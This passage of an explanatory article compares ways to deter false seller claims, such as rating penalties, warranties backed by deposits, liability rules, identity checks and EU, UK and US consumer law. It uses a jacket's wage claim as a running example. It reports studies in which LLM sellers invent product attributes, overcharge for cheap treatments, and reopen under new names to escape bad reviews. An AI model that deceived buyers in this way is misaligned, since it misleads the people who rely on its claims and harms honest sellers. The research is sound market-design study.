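penalty = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

D is the complaint rate, τ is the tolerance, r is the current rating on a scale from 0 to 1, c sets the overall severity, and λ sets how much harsher the penalty is for highly rated sellers. A seller with complaints on 6% of its sales loses nothing. At 20%, the penalty applies to the 12.5 percentage points above the tolerance. With the paper's λ of 3.6, a five-star seller loses about 1.6 times as much as a seller with two and a half stars and the same complaint rate.

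Yang and colleagues treat highly rated sellers more harshly because they assume that buyers scrutinize these sellers' claims less, so a smaller share of misled buyers will complain. The value of λ comes from this assumption, not from data on real buyers.

The last part of the design is a note in the prompt of the model that writes the listings. The note appears only after the rating falls. It reads "whatever you CHANGED in your last listing is hurting you", with an instruction to reverse the change, and doesn't mention honesty. In one version, a reminder stays in the prompt for the remaining rounds so the model doesn't start inventing claims again once its rating recovers.

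To compare penalties, the researchers added the share of buyers who were misled to the share of sales that honest sellers lost because of mistaken complaints. A lower total means higher welfare. Their design did best with all four models and, together with the note, closed most of the gap to a marketplace with perfect information. It was also the only penalty that cost honest sellers nothing:

| Policy | Sales that honest sellers kept |
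|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| Flat penalty without a tolerance | 91% |
| Three established rating and monitoring methods | 96% each |
| The new penalty without its tolerance | 89% |
| The new penalty | 100% |

The falling rating alone barely changed how much the models fabricated, but it protected buyers by sending fewer of them to dishonest sellers. Adding the note and the lasting reminder cut fabrication by about 60 percentage points for the two worst models and by 17 and 34 points for the others.

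Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, because the models invented claims freely when they had nothing to lose. But the note tells the model to undo its last change, so the models may just have been following that instruction. A marketplace also cannot control a seller's private prompts. It could send the note to the seller, but a seller that profits from invented claims could keep it from the model.

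### When buyers never find out

The penalty depends on misled buyers complaining more often than satisfied ones. Yang and colleagues calculate how much a careful liar can get away with by staying just within the tolerance. If d is the share of misled buyers who complain, e is the share of satisfied buyers who complain by mistake, and m is the extra margin the marketplace forgives, the fabrication that escapes any penalty is:

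me / (d − e)

With e at 5% and m at one half, the formula gives these results:

| Misled buyers who complain | Fabrication that escapes the penalty |
|---|---|
| 55% | 5% |
| 15% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 7.5% or fewer | All of it |

Buyers of a jacket falsely advertised as waterproof will complain after the first heavy rain. But factory wages are a credence attribute, meaning buyers can't check them even after purchase. Buyers misled about wages would therefore complain at about the same rate as buyers who were told the truth, so false wage claims would not lower the seller's five-star rating.

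Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty fails when complaints are indistinguishable from noise, and say the marketplace then needs a better signal. For wage claims, a marketplace could apply the same formula to the share of a factory's workers who report unpaid overtime to an independent hotline. The formula's tolerance would allow for a few mistaken reports, but a factory would escape the penalty if its managers frightened everyone into silence.

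### Why liability worked in simulated markets

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studied rules that limit how a seller can cheat. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 acted as both buyer and seller in a market for expert services, like car repair, where the mechanic knows what the car needs and the owner doesn't.

Each market had four sellers and four customers. Each customer had a big or a small problem with equal probability, and only the sellers could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both. A solved problem was worth 10 to the customer. A customer who stayed out of the market received 1.6.

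The study compared three conditions. With no rules, a seller could provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Under verifiability, customers could see which treatment they received, so the seller had to charge the price for that treatment. Under liability, the seller had to solve the customer's problem.

In one-round markets with no rules, sellers with no special instructions always planned to cheat, and customers stayed away. Under liability, every customer bought. The sellers still overcharged when they could, at an average price of 8. That left customers with 2, slightly more than if they had stayed out.

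Liability worked because the simulation made it impossible to leave a big problem unsolved, so nobody had to notice the fraud, prove it or collect any money. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) likewise found that AI sellers and AI buyers made no successful trades without liability, but noted that real markets enforce such rules imperfectly. For the jacket, the equivalent would be a guarantee that the factory pays decent wages, which is much stronger than a buyer's right to sue if it doesn't.

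Erlei and Meub also ran markets for 16 rounds and compared them with earlier experiments on people. The table shows how often sellers gave the cheap treatment for a big problem:

| Rules | Human sellers | GPT-5.1 sellers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | Nearly 100% |
| Customers can recognize sellers | 64% | 87% |
| Verifiability | 53% | 100% |
| Both | 36% | 99% |

In theory, verifiability should have been enough, because customers should prefer sellers with equal profit margins on both treatments. A seller that charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one earns 1 either way, so it has no reason to choose the wrong one. But the GPT-5.1 customers responded mainly to how low the prices were. In the one-round markets, sellers charged about 4 and 7 on average, which earned them more from the cheap treatment, yet every customer bought.

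Reputation had little effect for a similar reason. Customers could recognize a seller that had cheated them, but kept going back if its prices were low. They couldn't see other customers' experiences, so the experiment doesn't show what an assistant could achieve by pooling reports from millions of users. They also found out after each round how much they had earned, feedback that people don't get when they choose a jacket for the wages paid in its factory.

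Instructing the selling agents to care about fairness, or about the combined earnings of both sides, nearly eliminated this kind of fraud. But sellers write their own agents' instructions, and the agents that maximized combined earnings lost money.

### Warranties backed by a deposit

A seller can also offer a warranty, putting up money that it loses if its claim proves false. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested this in a ten-round market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all played by GPT-4o. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. Passing off a low-quality product as high-quality therefore earned $6, compared with $4 for an honest high-quality sale.

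With the warranty, a seller could deposit $8 to back a claim of high quality. A buyer who received low quality could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit, leaving the seller with a loss of $2. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, a seller who lies earns 6 − 8p dollars on average. When p is above one quarter, that is less than the $4 an honest seller earns.

The table gives averages over five runs:

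| | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' benefit | $776 | $1,485 |

The comparison puts ratings at a disadvantage because the buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, so a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. Lei and colleagues point out that a seller interested only in profit would have lied every time in this market and left its lies without a warranty. GPT-4o often sold honestly even with ratings alone, so the results reflect how one model from 2024 reacts to the rules more than what the incentives require. In the market with warranties, the remaining lies still earned the full $6 each, so no seller lost its deposit on them. When the researchers posted a message about a price war, warranties made little difference, with 8.0 deceptive sales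 per run compared with 9.8 without them.

The deposit has to be larger when a smaller share of false claims is exposed. In the jacket example, a seller that lies instead of complying saves 5.50 euros, so the deposit multiplied by the chance of losing it has to exceed that amount. A deposit of just over 22 euros is enough if a quarter of false claims lead to a successful challenge, but it has to exceed 275 euros if only 2% do.

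Large deposits also burden honest sellers. At 5% interest, tying up 275 euros for a year costs 13.75 euros, more than the 12-euro premium for decent labor. Deposits therefore suit claims that a buyer can easily disprove.

### Who would judge a staked labor claim?

*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested staked claims with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of product sales. The same team's working paper, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), describes an experiment of the same size in more detail.

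In the working paper, each participant played a buyer for up to seven rounds. Seven automated sellers advertised every product as high-quality, and for half of the participants, sellers could stake money on that claim. A buyer who paid for high quality and received low quality could challenge a staked claim for a small fee and win the stake.

Staking was associated with about 0.31 more units sold per product per round, and with a first sale more than three rounds earlier. That could help an honest newcomer with no ratings yet. But the automated sellers followed fixed scripts, such as always cheating or turning dishonest in the last round, so this version can't show whether stakes make sellers more honest. Lei and colleagues describe the sellers in the conference version as language models that cheated less when they could stake money.

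Buyers were worse off overall in the market with stakes. Staked products cost 20% more, while buyers' budgets stayed the same. Some participants also challenged true claims, hoping to win the stake, and lost the fee.

A program that knew each product's true quality decided every challenge. The researchers would eventually replace the program with a jury of platform users. Jurors could judge a torn seam from photographs, but they would know no more than the buyer about what a factory pays its workers.

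A judge of labor claims would need to be able to talk to workers away from the factory and have a precise definition of the claim. The auditors who set a living wage at $60 a month would decide the same challenge differently from the labor group that set it at $390. The brand and the factory shouldn't choose the judge, for the same reason they shouldn't choose the auditor.

Someone also has to pay for the evidence. A set of worker interviews that costs 20,000 euros would use up the 22-euro deposits on more than 900 jackets, so no single buyer would start a challenge. Workers already have the evidence, so a program could let them or their union bring challenges without a fee. The program would have to protect their identities, and a reward for winning could tempt some people to invent complaints.

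### Consumer law in late 2026

EU law has long banned misleading claims about products. Directive 2024/825, on empowering consumers for the green transition, made the rules more specific, and member states have had to apply them since September 27, 2026. Among other things, it bans:

- generic claims such as "eco-friendly", unless the seller can demonstrate recognized excellent environmental performance
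- environmental claims about a whole product that are true of only one part
- claims that a product is climate-neutral because the seller paid to offset its emissions
- sustainability labels that come from neither a public authority nor a certification scheme

The directive also covers the jacket, because it adds social characteristics to the features sellers must not mislead buyers about. Its introduction gives adequate wages as an example. A certification scheme must have an independent third party monitor whether companies comply. That should eliminate labels that brands award themselves, but a certifier can still rely on audits that factories know how to cheat.

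The proposed Green Claims Directive would have gone further by requiring independent verifiers to approve environmental claims before companies used them. In June 2025 the European Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and the final round of negotiations did not take place. The proposal didn't cover wages, so labor claims still would not have needed advance approval.

In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority used to need a court to establish that a company had broken consumer law. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide cases itself and fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Tying the fine to turnover keeps it from shrinking relative to sales as a company grows, as a fixed fine would.

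In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any kind of deceptive claim. Its Green Guides, last updated in 2012, explain how it judges environmental claims, but they are guidance and don't cover wages. A binding rule allows a label to say "Made in USA" without qualification only if all or virtually all of the product was made there, and violations can lead to civil penalties. In 2024 the retailer Williams-Sonoma agreed to pay about $3.2 million for breaking an earlier FTC order on such claims.

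Fines for claims about working conditions are less common, but in August 2025 Italy's competition authority fined two Armani companies 3.5 million euros for misleading statements about ethics and social responsibility. Workshops that made the group's leather goods had employed people off the books and removed safety devices from machines to speed up production. Armani rejected the decision and said it would appeal.

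The Armani case followed a criminal investigation in Milan, so the authority didn't rely on buyers to notice a problem. The fine was about 0.15% of the group's 2024 revenue of 2.3 billion euros. A company that expected to lose only that much would have little financial reason to change its suppliers, though the publicity may have cost Armani more than the fine.

### Seller, marketplace or agent provider

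These laws mainly target sellers, and using AI to write a listing is unlikely to excuse a false claim. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. By the same reasoning, a shop would be responsible for product attributes that its language model invented.

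Marketplaces have more protection. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform generally isn't liable for illegal content from its users unless it knows about the content and fails to act quickly. A detailed complaint about a false labor claim therefore matters even if the seller ignores it, because the marketplace can no longer say it didn't know. A platform can also lose its protection from liability under consumer law if it presents a product in a way that would make an average buyer think the platform itself was selling it.

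The law is less settled for companies that provide shopping agents. An assistant that displays a seller's text unchanged resembles a marketplace or a search engine. An assistant that turns "we aim to work with audited suppliers" into "made in audited factories" produces a new claim, which legal protections designed for other people's content don't fit well. OpenAI's terms require merchants to cover its losses from certain lawsuits, but that contract doesn't decide what either party owes the buyer.

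A buyer who overpaid 12 euros has little reason to sue any of the three. Most cases will depend on regulators, consumer groups and competitors, who can act for many buyers at once or have more at stake.

### Sellers who reopen under new names

Many penalties fail if a seller can abandon its name. In Lei and colleagues' ratings-only market, sellers reset their identities about 11 times per run. An established brand that loses its good name loses years of future sales. But if a new online shop costs 500 euros to open and sells 1,000 jackets before its rating collapses, losing the shop costs only 0.50 euros per jacket sold.

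*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a market in which twelve AI sellers offered used cars to twelve AI buyers. One dishonest operator controlled several of the sellers, advertised poor cars as better ones, and wrote in a different style under each name. When a seller's share of positive reviews fell below 30%, the operator closed it and opened a new one, which started at 80%.

The operator took less than 5% of all revenue when it had three of the twelve names and, depending on the buyers' model, 10% to 17% when it had nine. The buyers avoided most of the bad offers, but they also bought less. Bids fell from about ten per round to six as the number of dishonest names grew, so honest sellers may have lost trade too.

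Prompting the buyers to be skeptical reduced the operator's share of revenue by about 30% when the operator held six names. The prompt had them compare each price with the normal range for the advertised quality, check whether the rating fit the description, and look for patterns across listings. These checks work for cars because buyers discover the quality after the sale and leave reviews. A jacket seller who made a false claim about wages would rarely need a new name, because buyers would rarely discover that the claim was false.

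A marketplace could start new sellers with a much lower rating, but this would also hurt honest newcomers. Identity checks target dishonest sellers more precisely. The Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to collect traders' names, addresses, identification and payment details before letting them sell to EU consumers. The US INFORM Consumers Act has similar rules, but only for sellers with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue over 12 months, so an operator could try to avoid them by splitting its sales among many shops.

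An identity check shows which company runs a shop, but the same people can set up another company. An agent could look for shared owners, addresses or bank accounts and carry a bad record over to the new shop. A deposit avoids much of this work, because someone else already holds the money if the seller disappears.

### What each remedy needs

The remedies differ in what has to go right before a liar loses anything.

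| Remedy | What exposes the lie | Does the seller have to be identifiable? | What the seller can lose | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating penalty | Complaints from buyers or workers | Yes, or it starts again under a new name | Future sales | The marketplace |
| Deposit | A successful challenge or a random check | Less important, because the money is already in place | The deposit | An independent judge |
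| Refund or damages | A buyer who learns the truth and can prove it | Yes | Assets within the court's reach | A court |
| Regulator's fine | An investigation | Yes | Assets within the regulator's reach | A regulator, subject to appeal |
| Removal from the marketplace | A complaint or a review | Yes, or it reopens | Its account and future sales | The marketplace |

A large European brand has a reputation to protect and assets that a regulator can reach, so fines and lost sales can both deter it. A small overseas shop that exists for one season may have neither. For that shop, a deposit or a rule that the marketplace must pay refunds would be more effective.

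A deposit deters false claims only if they can be detected, and random checks could do this for wage claims. Suppose a certification program holds the deposit and checks some claims with the strict audit from the earlier example, which passes 14% of false claims and wrongly fails 5% of true ones. To deter a factory that can't afford to comply, the expected loss must be at least the 11.50 euros calculated earlier. The table assumes that a seller who fails an audit loses only the deposit, that the program holds the money for a year, and that interest is 5%.

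| Claims checked | Deposit needed per jacket | Cost of the deposit to an honest seller | Honest seller's gain after 6 euros for decent wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 134 euros | 7.35 euros | −1.35 euros |
| 1 in 4 | 53 euros | 3.34 euros | 2.66 euros |
| All | 13 euros | 1.34 euros | 4.66 euros |

The cost to an honest seller includes the interest and the risk of losing the deposit to a mistaken audit, but not the audits themselves, which someone would still have to pay for. At one check in ten, the deposit deters liars but costs honest sellers more than they can earn from the claim. At one in four, an honest claim is profitable if the audits cost less than 2.66 euros a jacket.
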